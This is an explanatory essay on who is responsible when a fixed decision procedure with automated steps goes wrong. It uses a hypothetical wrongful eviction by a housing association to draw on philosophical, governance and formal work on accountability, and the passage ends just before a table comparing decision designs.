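# Accountability in a Fixed Ethical Decision Procedure: Owners, Stakeholders and Automated Steps

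## What does it mean to be accountable for a decision?

A fixed decision procedure is a sequence of steps that an organisation sets in advance and follows in every case of a given kind. Hospitals use such procedures to order waiting lists, and councils use them to allocate school places. In many of these procedures, software collects the facts, proposes options or carries out the choice. Each of these is an automated step. A named person, the decision owner, chooses among the options. The stakeholders are the people whose interests the choice affects, whether or not anyone asks for their views.

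When a case ends badly, the person it harmed will want to know who was responsible. This is usually easy to answer when one person decides alone. But a procedure divides the work among several people and programs, and "responsible" has several meanings that may not all apply to the same person.

Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, divide decision-making into three components. The moderator notices a problem and turns it into a definite question, the generator analyses the data and builds possible solutions, and the decider picks one of them for action. In their running example of a delivery firm, the moderator sees that the drivers' rounds are unsatisfactory and asks how to serve every client in a day, the generator draws up routes and compares them, and the decider chooses a route. A person or software can fill each role, or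 the two can share it in any proportion. So it may be true that a human being "makes the decision" when she is only the decider, and software has already framed the question and drawn up the list of options.

### A housing case

Suppose a housing association, a non-profit landlord that lets homes at low rents, handles rent arrears by a fixed decision procedure. Software checks the rent accounts once a week. When a tenant is eight weeks behind, it compiles a file and proposes three options: a repayment plan, a transfer to a cheaper home, or court action for eviction. A housing manager, the decision owner, chooses one. The association then consults a tenants' panel, which can comment on the choice but cannot overrule it, and software sends the notice. Software is therefore both moderator and generator, and the manager is the decider.

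One tenant loses his home this way although he has paid his rent. The program that reads in bank payments had credited several of his to a neighbour's account. A rent officer was supposed to check the accounts against the bank statements every month but had fallen behind. The association's systems manager had heard in the spring that payments were going astray and left the program running. The head of housing, who designed the procedure, had decided that nobody needed to recheck an account before a notice went out. The housing manager read the file, saw a large debt and two unanswered letters, and chose court action. The panel raised no objection, and the court relied on the association's figures.

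| Question | Sense of responsibility | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what caused the error? | causal responsibility | the payments program |
| Whose job was it to prevent it? | role-responsibility | the rent officer |
| Whose values did the choice express? | attributability | the housing manager |
| Who must explain and justify what happened? | answerability | the head of housing |
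| Who may face blame or sanctions? | accountability | the systems manager |
| Who must pay? | liability | the association |

One person can be the answer to all six questions, as when a man who lets out a single room misreads his own notebook and evicts his lodger. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Boxer quotes in full in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers because that was his job, and responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property. He was also morally responsible for the deaths. People rarely notice that the word has several senses, perhaps because one person can be responsible in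 nearly all of them at once.

### Causes and jobs

Causation is the least demanding of the six. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, count anything that was *a* cause of the outcome as causally responsible, whether or not it was the main one. They borrow a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The misplaced payments, the manager's choice and the program that sent the notice all pass this test for the eviction, because without any one of them the remaining conditions would not have been enough. The panel's silence fails the test if the manager would have gone ahead whatever the panel thought. The nearest cause of the wrong figure itself is the payments program.

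Being the cause of something does not imply being to blame for it, whether the cause is a storm, a program or a person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused it, but he may well be blameless. People evidently find it hard not to infer blame from cause. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England, the body that leads the English health service, advises people who investigate patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause" at all.

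Whose job it was depends on people's roles. Hart tied role-responsibility to the duties that come with a distinctive place in an organisation. His best guess was that only fairly extensive duties count, those that need care or attention over a period of time. A soldier whose officer tells him to pick up one piece of litter has a duty, but we wouldn't call the litter his responsibility. Keeping the rent accounts right is a responsibility by this standard, and it was the rent officer's. The program that sends the notices has a task, and Porter and colleagues think that is all software can have, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent.

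The rent officer may not have done anything wrong. Porter and colleagues propose that whoever assigns a role should state it clearly, fit it to its context, make it achievable with the support available and keep it from conflicting with the person's other duties. An officer with two days a month to check six thousand accounts cannot do the job, and the complaint is then against whoever set the workload. A job can also go undone because nobody thinks it is theirs. Bellenguez and colleagues describe how the analysts who design a decision tool and the decision-makers who use it may each think a problem is the other's responsibility. The housing manager could easily have assumed that files were checked before they reached her, while the people who built the software assumed that she would check them.

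### Whose decision it was, and who has to explain it

Most later work on the remaining senses of moral responsibility starts from an exchange between the philosophers Susan Wolf and Gary Watson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. According to some theories, people are responsible for conduct that comes from their own values. Wolf thought this kind of responsibility superficial. A terrible upbringing can give someone terrible values, and showing that her conduct comes from them does not settle whether she deserves blame. Watson replied in 1996 that this kind of responsibility, which he called attributability, is not superficial, because such conduct shows what a person stands for, and this matters a great deal in ethical life. But he agreed with Wolf that there is more to responsibility. People also make demands on one another and respond adversely to those who fail to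 meet them. This practice is accountability, and it raises a question of fairness that attributability does not.

The choice of court action is attributable to the housing manager. She had a repayment plan in front of her and judged two unanswered letters reason enough to pass it over, where another manager with the same file might have telephoned. This remains so after everyone learns that the figure was wrong. The false figure explains why there was a choice to make; it does not explain why she made the harsher one. If she learned the work in an office that prized quick evictions, the choice is no less hers, though on Watson's view her training may bear on how far it is fair to sanction her. (All this assumes that she understood and endorsed whatever values the software had built into the options, a condition on which Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, insists.)

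Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that answerability is a third sense of responsibility. People are answerable when they are open to assessment of the reasons they take to justify their actions. He illustrates the difference from accountability with a married couple. George gives Martha carnations every anniversary despite her increasingly broad hints that she dislikes them, and she is privately disappointed in him. In another version, she discovers that he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks Martha holds George answerable for the carnations and accountable for the affairs, because only the affairs breach a demand that defines the marriage.

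Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, denies that there are three senses of moral responsibility and argues that answerability is the only kind. If Martha loses her temper about the carnations and asks George, with open resentment, why he bothers, he is still the same man who has done the same thing, so his responsibility cannot have changed its kind. Failings differ only in how serious they are and how strongly others respond to them. This seems right about George, but a single kind of responsibility fits an organisation less well, because one person can give the reasons while another faces the sanction. Smith herself allows that liability to legal punishment may have conditions of its own.

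In the housing case, more than one person has to give reasons. The housing manager can explain why she preferred court action to a repayment plan, but not why an unchecked figure could lead to a man losing his home, which is presumably what he most wants to know. The head of housing, who considered adding a further check and decided against it, can explain that.

People can demand an explanation for a decision before anyone has proved fault. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, gives the example of a driver who has run into a neighbour's parked car. The neighbour should not blame him straight away, but may expect an explanation, and may criticise him for walking off with a shrug. The driver might explain that he swerved to avoid a small boy, or that the steering failed even though he had maintained the car conscientiously. Either explanation would clear him of blame, but by giving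 it he accepts that he had to answer for the damage. The head of housing likewise owes the tenant an explanation even if leaving out the check was a sensible decision at the time.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually require two things for blame, control and knowledge. Duff illustrates both with a Ming vase. A visitor who knocks it over is not to blame if a running child pushed him into it, because he lacked control. He is also not to blame if someone had just put the vase behind the door he was opening, because he did not know it was there and nobody could have expected him to. Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that people owe one another.

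The housing manager had control, since she could have chosen the repayment plan, but it is less clear whether she knew enough to be blamed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may have to be aware of before others can blame her: what she is doing, what makes it wrong, what its consequences will be, and what she could do instead. The manager knew that a family home was at stake and that she had alternatives, but she did not know that the man she was evicting had paid.

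Ignorance excuses unless it is itself blameworthy. Suppose a line at the top of every file advises managers to ring the tenant before choosing court action, and a manager skips the call and so decides without knowing something the tenant would have told her. Most philosophers would trace the blame back to the skipped call. Zimmerman, Rosen and some others argue that she is to blame for skipping it only if she was aware at the time that she ought not to. If she was not, she is to blame only if that ignorance was itself blameworthy, and so on back to a moment when somebody knowingly did wrong. Such moments are probably rare, so on this view blame is rare too. Their opponents answer that awareness need not be at the front of the mind. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, and if only conscious thoughts counted, anybody could escape blame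 by taking care not to think. The opponents seem to have the stronger case where people take the same kind of decision many times a week, since repetition stops them from thinking about it.

The systems manager's case needs less argument, because the manager knew that payments were going astray and had the power to stop the program but did not use it. Philosophers could still disagree about how much the manager had to foresee. Some hold that a person is blameworthy for a consequence only if she believed that something of exactly that kind might happen, which here would mean an eviction. Others think it is enough to have believed that somebody might come to harm, and by that weaker requirement the systems manager is plainly to blame. If nobody in the association had met both conditions, the tenant would have faced what philosophers call a responsibility gap, an outcome for which it seems fitting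 to hold someone responsible although nobody qualifies.

### Accountable to whom

Someone can deserve blame and still have nobody to answer to. Smith holds that a person is answerable if a demand for justification would make sense, even when no one is in a position to make it. Scholars of government use "accountability" for something more concrete. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

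This excludes much of what organisations call accountability. If the association publishes its eviction figures, it is being transparent, which may help a forum, but no particular body has to examine the figures and nobody has to defend them. Writers disagree about whether accountability requires a threat of consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens thinks the threat is necessary because an actor who risks nothing is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum. Many ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, cannot impose penalties. They expose the fault and leave it to a parliament to apply pressure.

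The tenants' panel is not currently an accountability forum. It comments before the notice goes out, and Bovens classes consultation and participation as contributions to a decision, which lack justification, judgement and consequences. The panel would come closer if it met again after an eviction, could call in the housing manager to explain it, and had some way to attach consequences to a bad answer.

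A forum must also decide whom to call to account. It can treat the whole organisation as the actor, summon the person at the top, hold every member responsible for what the organisation did, or judge individuals by what each contributed. Bovens finds the last option the most morally adequate, but it is laborious, and courts and administrative forums often turn to the organisation because they then need not work out which official did what. An ombudsman who took up the tenant's complaint would probably write to the association. The association's board would question its chief executive, who might have to resign over a mistake she had no part in. Only an internal disciplinary hearing would deal with the systems manager, and the tenant might never hear of it. If nobody told the board about the warning in the spring, there would be no hearing, and the systems manager would be accountable to no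 one, though just as blameworthy.

### Who pays

Duff uses "liability" for openness to blame or to criminal conviction, but a person or an organisation can also owe compensation for a harm without deserving blame. In common law countries such as England and the United States, a negligence claim succeeds if the defendant breached a duty of care to the claimant and the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Under vicarious liability, an employer can have to pay for a wrong that an employee committed. The tenant also has a contract, his tenancy, and Porter and colleagues note that contractual duties run only between the parties, except in very limited cases. His contract is with the association, not with the rent officer or the firm that wrote the payments program. The association will therefore have to pay him, and probably would even if every member of its staff had a good excuse.

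## Can a procedure itself be accountable, or only the people who adopt and run it?

The housing manager could truthfully say that she followed the procedure, and the tenant might answer that the procedure itself wronged him. He might only mean that somebody designed it badly, or he might mean it literally, since nobody in the office decided that a man who had paid his rent should lose his home.

### A method in seven steps

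Several of the fixed methods that universities teach for ethical decisions derive from one that the philosopher Michael Davis published in *Ethics and the University* (1999). Clarkson University's *Davis' Seven Step Guide for Ethical Decision Making* is a one-page adaptation of it. Suppose the housing manager applies this guide to the tenant's case. She states the problem, which may begin as only a feeling of discomfort about the decision. She checks the facts, because many problems disappear on closer examination, and here a telephone call might have settled the matter. She identifies the relevant factors, such as the people involved, the law, professional codes and practical constraints. She lists her options, and looks beyond a plain yes or no by asking who could help her. She tests the options and makes a choice. Finally she reviews these steps and asks what would make her less likely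 to face such a decision again, perhaps a change in the association's policy.

Most of the ethical judgement is in the tests. Court action fails the harm test, because a repayment plan would do less harm. It fails the publicity test if the person deciding would not want to read about her choice in the newspaper, and the reversibility test if she would think it a bad choice were she the tenant. It passes the organisation test, since the association's lawyers see nothing wrong with it. According to the Clarkson guide, an option that fails every test is unlikely to be ethically acceptable, and one that passes them all probably is. If the results are mixed for every option, the user has to weigh the options by how well they meet the tests. The guide gives no scale for doing this, although most hard cases presumably produce mixed results.

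Other versions differ in detail. University of Northern Iowa's *Decision-Making Framework for Business Ethics* has a separate step for stakeholders, asks for three to five options and calls the choice tentative. Daniel Vallero's six-step method, in SERC's teaching resource *Ethical Decision-Making*, tells users to resolve conflicts among values and rules but gives no technique for doing so. The Embassy of Good Science's *The Seven Steps Method*, for people who review research ethics, traces the approach to a list of seven questions from 1990 and encourages users who have time to go back and revise their earlier answers. All these methods are for a person who is thinking something through. The housing association's procedure is also a fixed sequence, but it divides the steps among different people and programs and never sends anyone back to an earlier step.

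### Following the procedure and doing the right thing

A method for reaching decisions is different from an account of what makes a decision right. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to defend the theory that an action is right if and only if no available alternative would do more good. Critics had objected that nobody could put the theory into practice, because a person who stops to compare the consequences of rescuing a drowning man and not rescuing him has in effect chosen not to rescue him. They also argued that since calculating is itself an action, a consistent utilitarian would have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end.

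Bales thought these objections might well succeed against a way of making decisions, but that they left the theory untouched. In a Polish version of the paper, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), he compares the theory with the definition Socrates wanted from Euthyphro, of the feature that makes pious things pious. Someone could have the right definition and still lack a quick way to tell whether an act is pious. Likewise, right actions could be those with the best consequences even if estimating consequences is a poor way to find them. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, connects this separation of the theory from the decision method with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton, and calls the resulting view indirect utilitarianism.

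"We followed the procedure" and "we did the right thing" are different claims whether or not utilitarianism is true. In the housing case, the manager followed the procedure but did not do the right thing. She could also have ignored the file, acted on a hunch and done the right thing. To defend itself, the association has to show that the procedure was a good one to adopt, so whoever adopted it has to answer how often it goes wrong, how badly, and what the alternatives would have done.

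In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) used "decision procedure" to mean a reasonable method for testing the principles that settle which of several competing interests should prevail, a more ambitious aim than setting out office steps. He modelled it on the way logicians test the rules of inductive reasoning. The method starts with competent judges, people of ordinary intelligence who know the facts, keep an open mind and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. It uses only their considered judgments, which concern real conflicts and follow a careful inquiry in which everyone concerned had a fair chance to speak. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain and must feel certain of the verdict, and other competent judges must have reached the same verdict on similar cases. The judge must also not have reached it by deliberately applying ethical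 principles, because the test would then be circular.

The next step is to look for principles that would produce the same verdicts, case by case, if someone applied them consciously. Rawls had more confidence in principles that also win free assent after open discussion, settle cases people had found puzzling, and sometimes lead people to decide that a conflicting judgment was mistaken. Everyday rules come last. A rule is a maxim that records what the principles imply for a common type of case, and one justifies following it by showing that they do imply it. The association's threshold of eight weeks' arrears would need this kind of justification, which nobody could find by studying the threshold itself.

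### Why fix the steps at all?

People can plan around a rule they know in advance. A tenant who knows that a file opens at eight weeks can ask for help at six, and tenants who think eight weeks is too short can object before any of them is in trouble. They can do neither if an official judges each case as it comes.

A fixed rule also makes it easier to treat like cases alike. Rawls's first principle of justice, proposed in 1951, is that the same principles must apply to every claim in a conflict, and his second includes a ban on denying any claim without a reason. Software helps with the first because, as Bellenguez and colleagues point out, an algorithm has to recommend the same result whenever the input is the same. Fixed steps also leave records. In the housing case, an auditor could find the payment that went to the wrong account, the check that the rent officer missed and the date on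 which the manager made her choice. If the manager had decided everything in her head, the auditor would have only her recollection.

Another argument is that people who judge case by case make exceptions for themselves. Bales discusses the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked everyone to heat their rooms to no more than 50°F. He reasons that nearly all the English will comply, that a few warm rooms cannot affect the war, and that a warm Frenchman is better than a cold one. Each step seems reasonable, but if everybody reasoned like this, the war would be lost. Partly for this reason, and partly because people often lack the time to weigh each case, utilitarians such as J. J. C. Smart allowed themselves rules of thumb. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, goes further, arguing that consequentialists,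 who judge actions by their results, should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate.

These are good arguments, though the one about treating like cases alike is weaker than it looks. The man who had paid his rent had the same file as a man who had not, so the software treated them alike even though their cases differed in the respect that mattered most.

### Can anyone write the rules down?

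Better data would have prevented that mistake, but some philosophers think even perfect data would not be enough, because nobody can express a sound moral outlook as a set of rules. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) questions the common assumption that people who reliably act well must know general principles that, together with the facts of a situation, determine the right action. He finds this quite implausible for any reasonably adult moral outlook. However thoughtfully someone drew up a code, cases would arise where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, even if she had not changed her mind, because no formula had captured her view in the first place.

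McDowell's example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that somebody has a right, and sparing someone else's feelings would be a mistake. Being kind includes telling these situations apart. McDowell answers the objection that there can be no consistency without rules with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 continues the series correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, believing that he is going on as before. His earlier answers all fitted the rule, but they did not guarantee that he would carry on as everyone else does. If this is right, a formula cannot guarantee consistency even in arithmetic, because somebody still has to see what counts as doing the same thing again.

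Dancy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, argues that a reason in one case may count for nothing, or for the opposite, in another. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if I believe I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. An act's illegality usually counts against it but may count in its favour when the point is to protest against a bad law. The housing manager took two unanswered letters as a sign that the tenant was avoiding his debts, but they are no such sign if the tenant has paid and assumes the letters are a clerical error. On Dancy's view, moral principles are at best crutches, and may even lead people who rely on them into error.

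A procedure can use principles without being a complete code. Principles can be absolute, so that every broken promise is wrong, or contributory, so that breaking a promise always counts against an action but doesn't settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* attributes an intermediate position to W. D. Ross, who accepted general principles about what counts but did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. A procedure built on Ross's position would fix the list of things to consider and leave the weighing to a person, which is roughly what the seven-step method does. Dancy would object to the fixed list as well, but an organisation with hundreds of cases a month probably needs one, at least so that a tired manager doesn't forget to ask about children.

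Muresan (2012), in *A Pluralist Ethical Decision-making Procedure*, gives a reason to expect verdicts to vary even among people who share a moral creed. He observes that several members of the Romanian Parliament, all active supporters of Christian morality, took opposite sides on legalising prostitution. In his view, no ethical test is an algorithm, because whoever applies it has to choose which effects are relevant and estimate how likely they are. He treats tests as milestones for deliberation, and recommends that a panel apply several and then, with a coordinator's help, exchange arguments until their verdicts converge.

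Bellenguez and colleagues describe how analysts have to settle a tool's rules for the general case before anybody uses it, while real situations keep producing events that the input data do not reflect. The people who use the tool know many of the awkward cases, but much of that knowledge comes from practice and has never been written down. The problem grows when one tool serves many offices, because the managers disagree with one another and some future users have not yet been hired. But if managers are free to depart from the tool, they can also depart from the ethical safeguards that its designers put in.

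### What twenty people did with a kidney

Transplant services already use fixed rules and software to match kidneys to patients, and some researchers have proposed training models on the public's moral judgments to guide such decisions. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty members of the American public to find out whether such models capture how people reason. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee designing the rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which facts about patients should matter, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs, explaining their choices aloud. The patients differed in the years of life they stood to gain, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

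Many existing models are linear. Each fact gets a fixed weight, and a patient's score is the weighted sum:

score = w₁ × (years of life gained) + w₂ × (dependents) + w₃ × (years waiting) + …

A weighted-sum model gives the kidney to the patient with the higher score, and a second child adds exactly as much to that score as the first. One participant rejected this and counted only whether a patient had any dependents, because they thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Others gave dependents weight only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the two patients were close in other respects. Half of the twenty participants used thresholds or similar adjustments that a weighted sum cannot represent. After reading descriptions of five decision strategies, many said that assigning weights came closest to what they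 did, but they could not give the weights precisely. A model made of if-then rules can represent thresholds better, but Keswani and colleagues think it might need an unworkable number of rules, which would also have to differ from person to person.

Four participants changed their minds during the interview about whether some fact mattered, typically while explaining their reasons. Six lacked confidence in their judgments or said that more information might change them. This is some evidence for McDowell's claim, since people discovered what they thought by meeting particular cases. But the study was small, its participants were lay people judging imaginary patients, and the researchers picked the last two pairs because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them between occasions. Few of the participants' answers would count as considered judgments by Rawls's standards,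 because he excluded hypothetical cases, preferred cases that were not especially difficult, and required judgments to be certain and stable.

A fixed rule would not necessarily allocate kidneys worse than these twenty people. A rule can be a good way of deciding without resembling anyone's reasoning, and if the same person gives different answers on different days, that is a reason to have a rule. Keswani and colleagues report that many participants, when asked how they had decided, instead described the policy they would recommend, and treat this as a limitation of their method. It may also show that people have some sense that choosing well once is a different task from choosing a rule for everybody.

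### Where the answers would come from

Could a fixed procedure, even one as good as one could reasonably make it, be the party that answers when a case goes wrong? Accountability in Bovens's sense has several parts, and a procedure may satisfy some of them better than others.

The tenant gets a fairly good explanation from the procedure. He can read the criteria and see the date of each step in the log, which is more than many human officials would offer him. But the log includes a reason for setting the threshold at eight weeks rather than twelve only if the head of housing wrote one there, and then the reason is hers. He would have to ask her any further question, such as whether she had thought about people who are paid every three months.

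Reconsidering is harder for a procedure. Rawls required a competent judge to be willing to think again in light of evidence and reasons that others offer. The arrears rule gives the same result after an objection as before, until someone rewrites it. A procedure may include a review, as Davis's does in its final step, but the review only gives a person an occasion to reconsider. Software can be more flexible than a rule on paper. A program could read the tenant's bank statement, withdraw the file and write to explain why, but it would be correcting the case by standards that other people had chosen for it. The arrears program could not consider an objection to the standards themselves, such as that the association should not evict people over eight weeks' rent at all.

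An apology requires someone to admit that a wrong was theirs and to undertake to do better. The software can print a letter with the word "sorry" in it, but if the tenant accepts the letter, he will accept it as coming from the association. Sanctions don't work on a procedure either. The association can switch the program off or repeal the rule, and this may well protect the next tenant, but it leaves neither the program nor the rule worse off, and the association pays to replace them.

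People can examine a procedure when they hold someone to account, and the obvious people to answer for it are those who adopted it. Muresan separates two stages that organisations often combine. In his scheme, a panel of experts gives a moral verdict on a proposed policy, and then a body representing the whole society or organisation decides whether to adopt it, on moral, economic, political and other grounds. The institution that asked for the verdict can go ahead with the policy even when the experts have rejected it, but it cannot then give the ethical review as the reason for what happens next.

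### The organisation as an agent

The best argument on the other side concerns the organisation, not its rules. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group with a settled way of forming judgments and acting on them can be an agent in its own right, with views that are not just the sum of its members' views. Suppose that a committee of three may approve an eviction only if the debt is real and no repayment plan would work. Ann believes both things. Bob believes that the debt is real but that a plan would work. Cara believes that no plan would work but doubts the debt. A majority thinks that the debt is real, a majority thinks that no plan would work, and a majority opposes eviction. If the committee votes on the two conditions and follows the logic, it will evict a tenant whom two of its three members would have let stay. List and Pettit think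 that a group has to organise itself in some such way if its decisions are to be consistent over time. (What this does to the responsibility of Ann, Bob and Cara is a separate question, with a formal literature of its own.)

They set three conditions for holding an agent responsible: it must face a morally significant choice, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options morally, and have control over which option it takes. The housing association seems to meet all three. It makes choices about people's homes, its board can discuss whether the arrears rule is fair and ask for figures, and it can change the rule. The arrears program fails the second condition because it has no means of judging whether an eviction is fair, and whatever control it has is minimal.

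List and Pettit also have a practical reason for blaming groups. If only individuals could be responsible, people could arrange their work, deliberately or not, so that each had a good excuse and nobody was responsible for the harm they did together. Holding the group responsible gives its members a reason to repair its structure. Those who designed the structure and those who acted for the group may also be responsible, so the association's responsibility would not excuse the head of housing.

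List (2021) extended the argument to software in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Since organisations can be responsible without being human, he tentatively accepts that software could be too, under the right conditions. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to another party. Bellenguez and colleagues reject the idea that software could be responsible, arguing that algorithms are not autonomous, voluntary or conscious in the philosophical sense. The disagreement depends on whether responsibility requires consciousness. If it does, organisations cannot be responsible either, since a housing association has no experiences beyond those of the people in it. The arrears program would fail List's conditions too, so it would not be responsible on either view.

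Two objections to blaming organisations have some force. An association feels no guilt, and a fine on a non-profit landlord comes out of its tenants' rents. The first seems less serious, because an organisation can do much of what guilt leads a person to do, such as admitting the fault, compensating the victim and changing its ways. The second is a reason to choose sanctions carefully, for example by replacing the board or imposing an inspector. Neither objection supports the idea that a procedure could be responsible, and the argument from group agency counts against it. An organisation can be responsible only because its members can ask whether its rules are right and act on the answer. List and Pettit regard a group with no way of raising moral questions as badly designed. An association that could no longer question its arrears rule would lack this ability, much as its software does.

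### Four conditions for a fair procedure

From the late 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied what conditions must surround a procedure to give the people it affects reason to accept its results. They had American health insurers in mind, and set out their answer at length in *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002). Insurers must refuse some treatments to some people, and reasonable people disagree about the principles for doing so. Because there is no agreed standard for judging the results, Daniels and Sabin concentrated on the process. Their proposal, called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions.

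| Condition | What it requires | Can a fixed rule meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can find out the decisions and the reasons for them | Largely |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the question | Only after people have settled what is relevant |
| Appeal | People can challenge a decision, and the organisation can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments | No, though a rule can guarantee a hearing |
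| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure that the organisation keeps to the other three | No |

Publicity is easy to achieve with a fixed rule, because the association can publish the rule and its reasons once, for everybody. The manager's own choice among the three options is the exception. If she does not write down why she preferred court action, the tenant will have reasons for the opening of his file but none for the decision that led to him losing his home.

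A rule can exclude irrelevant facts, such as a tenant's religion, more reliably than a person can, but somebody must first decide which facts are relevant. The kidney interviews show how far thoughtful people can differ on this. Some participants thought it obvious that a patient's dependents should count, while others thought it unfair to people without children. Daniels and Sabin leave such questions to "fair-minded" people who want terms that everyone can justify to everyone else. This approach narrows the range of acceptable reasons but doesn't always settle on one.

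An appeal needs a person because it exists for cases that the rule got wrong. The procedure can usefully set a deadline, supply a form and hold back the notice until someone has ruled on the appeal, but a person must look at the bank statement and see that the file is mistaken, or hear an argument that nobody considered when writing the rule. The tenant never consented to anything beyond his tenancy agreement, and a real appeal might have helped him more than any number of consultations. Software can also do part of the enforcement, such as blocking every notice that has no appeal decision attached. But offices under pressure get round such blocks by ticking the box for an appeal that nobody heard, and an inspector or regulator has to notice and act.

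### Accountability sinks

Dan Davies, a writer who has worked as an investment bank analyst, describes in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) what happens when the last two conditions are missing. He calls the result an accountability sink, an arrangement that separates a decision from anyone who could answer for it, often through a rule that nobody present can change. A rule book, a computer system or a set of best practices can do this. The person harmed by the decision can complain only to someone who did not make it and cannot change it, and the complaint goes no further. Davies stresses the loss of information as much as the injustice, because the people who could change the rule never find out that it is going wrong.

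Accountability sinks can comfort the people who work with them. One participant in the kidney interviews liked the idea that a computer would do the calculations, so that he or she could follow its result and "not have to feel regret or guilt about it". That relief is not always bad. A doctor who had to agonise over every patient on a waiting list might not last long in the job, and there is no point in bribing or bullying a clerk who has no power to bend a rule. These are reasons to keep the power to change a rule away from the people who apply it, but they don't justify leaving those people with no way to reach whoever has that power.

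In the housing association that person is the head of housing, who can change the arrears procedure in a morning. The tenant calls the main number. The person who answers can see his balance, the two letters and the date of the notice. She has a screen for recording questions about an account but none for complaints about the procedure, so she enters his call as a question about his balance. The association later replies that the account is in arrears and that staff have followed the procedure.

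## Can a divided decision leave nobody responsible?

An ombudsman who reads every record in the tenant's case and interviews everybody may still struggle to name the person responsible for the eviction, because the rent officer, the systems manager, the head of housing and the housing manager all contributed and none of them did it alone. The political scientist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought the two common answers, that the person at the top is responsible for everything and that everybody is responsible together, both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official had helped to cause the outcome and had acted willingly,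 and then to examine that official's excuses.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, and many hands was one of the four barriers she described. Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022) restate the other three in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. Developers treat bugs as unavoidable and therefore nobody's fault. People blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Software companies disclaim liability for what they own, often in terms that customers accept by opening a package or clicking a button. In the housing case, the supplier could easily say that every payments program misfiles something, the person on the telephone could say that the system put the tenant in arrears, and the licence could exclude compensation. Cooper (2024) argues in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* that these barriers come from how organisations produce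 and install software, not from the nature of software. When a program replaces staff, the accountability those people carried can be lost.

A determined ombudsman might get past all four barriers, but there may be nobody to find. Logicians and game theorists have studied this possibility by assuming that everyone knows exactly who did what. They then ask whether the rules for combining people's choices can produce an outcome for which no individual is responsible. (Philosophers also speak of responsibility gaps when software that learns causes harm, which is a different problem.)

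### The power to prevent an outcome

Most of this work starts from a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1969, that a person is morally responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, are among those who turn this principle into a definition. Under their definition, a party is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process that led to it, the party had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. A strategy is a plan that settles what the party will do at each of its turns.

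To find out who had such a strategy, we can draw the procedure as a tree, with a branch for each choice and an outcome at each tip. For one party, say the manager, we mark every tip at which the tenant stays. Then we work backwards, marking each point where she has an action that leads to a marked point whatever the others do. From any marked point, she can make sure that the tenant stays. If he loses his home and the path to that outcome ran through a marked point, she is responsible for the loss.

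A responsibility gap, in this formal sense, is an outcome for which no single party is responsible, while diffusion of responsibility occurs when more than one party is. The procedure for launching American Minuteman missiles can produce both. The president must authorise a launch, and then two officers must turn keys twelve feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If the country is under attack and the president does nothing, nobody is responsible for the failure to respond, because the president could not have ensured that both officers turned their keys.

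### Three ways to divide the decision

The housing case is easier to analyse in a simplified form. Let the manager and the panel each either object to an eviction or keep silent, and let the court grant every order that the association asks for. In design A, only the manager's view counts. In design B, the eviction goes ahead unless both object. In design C, either objection stops it. For each combination of views, this is who is counterfactually responsible if the tenant loses his home:

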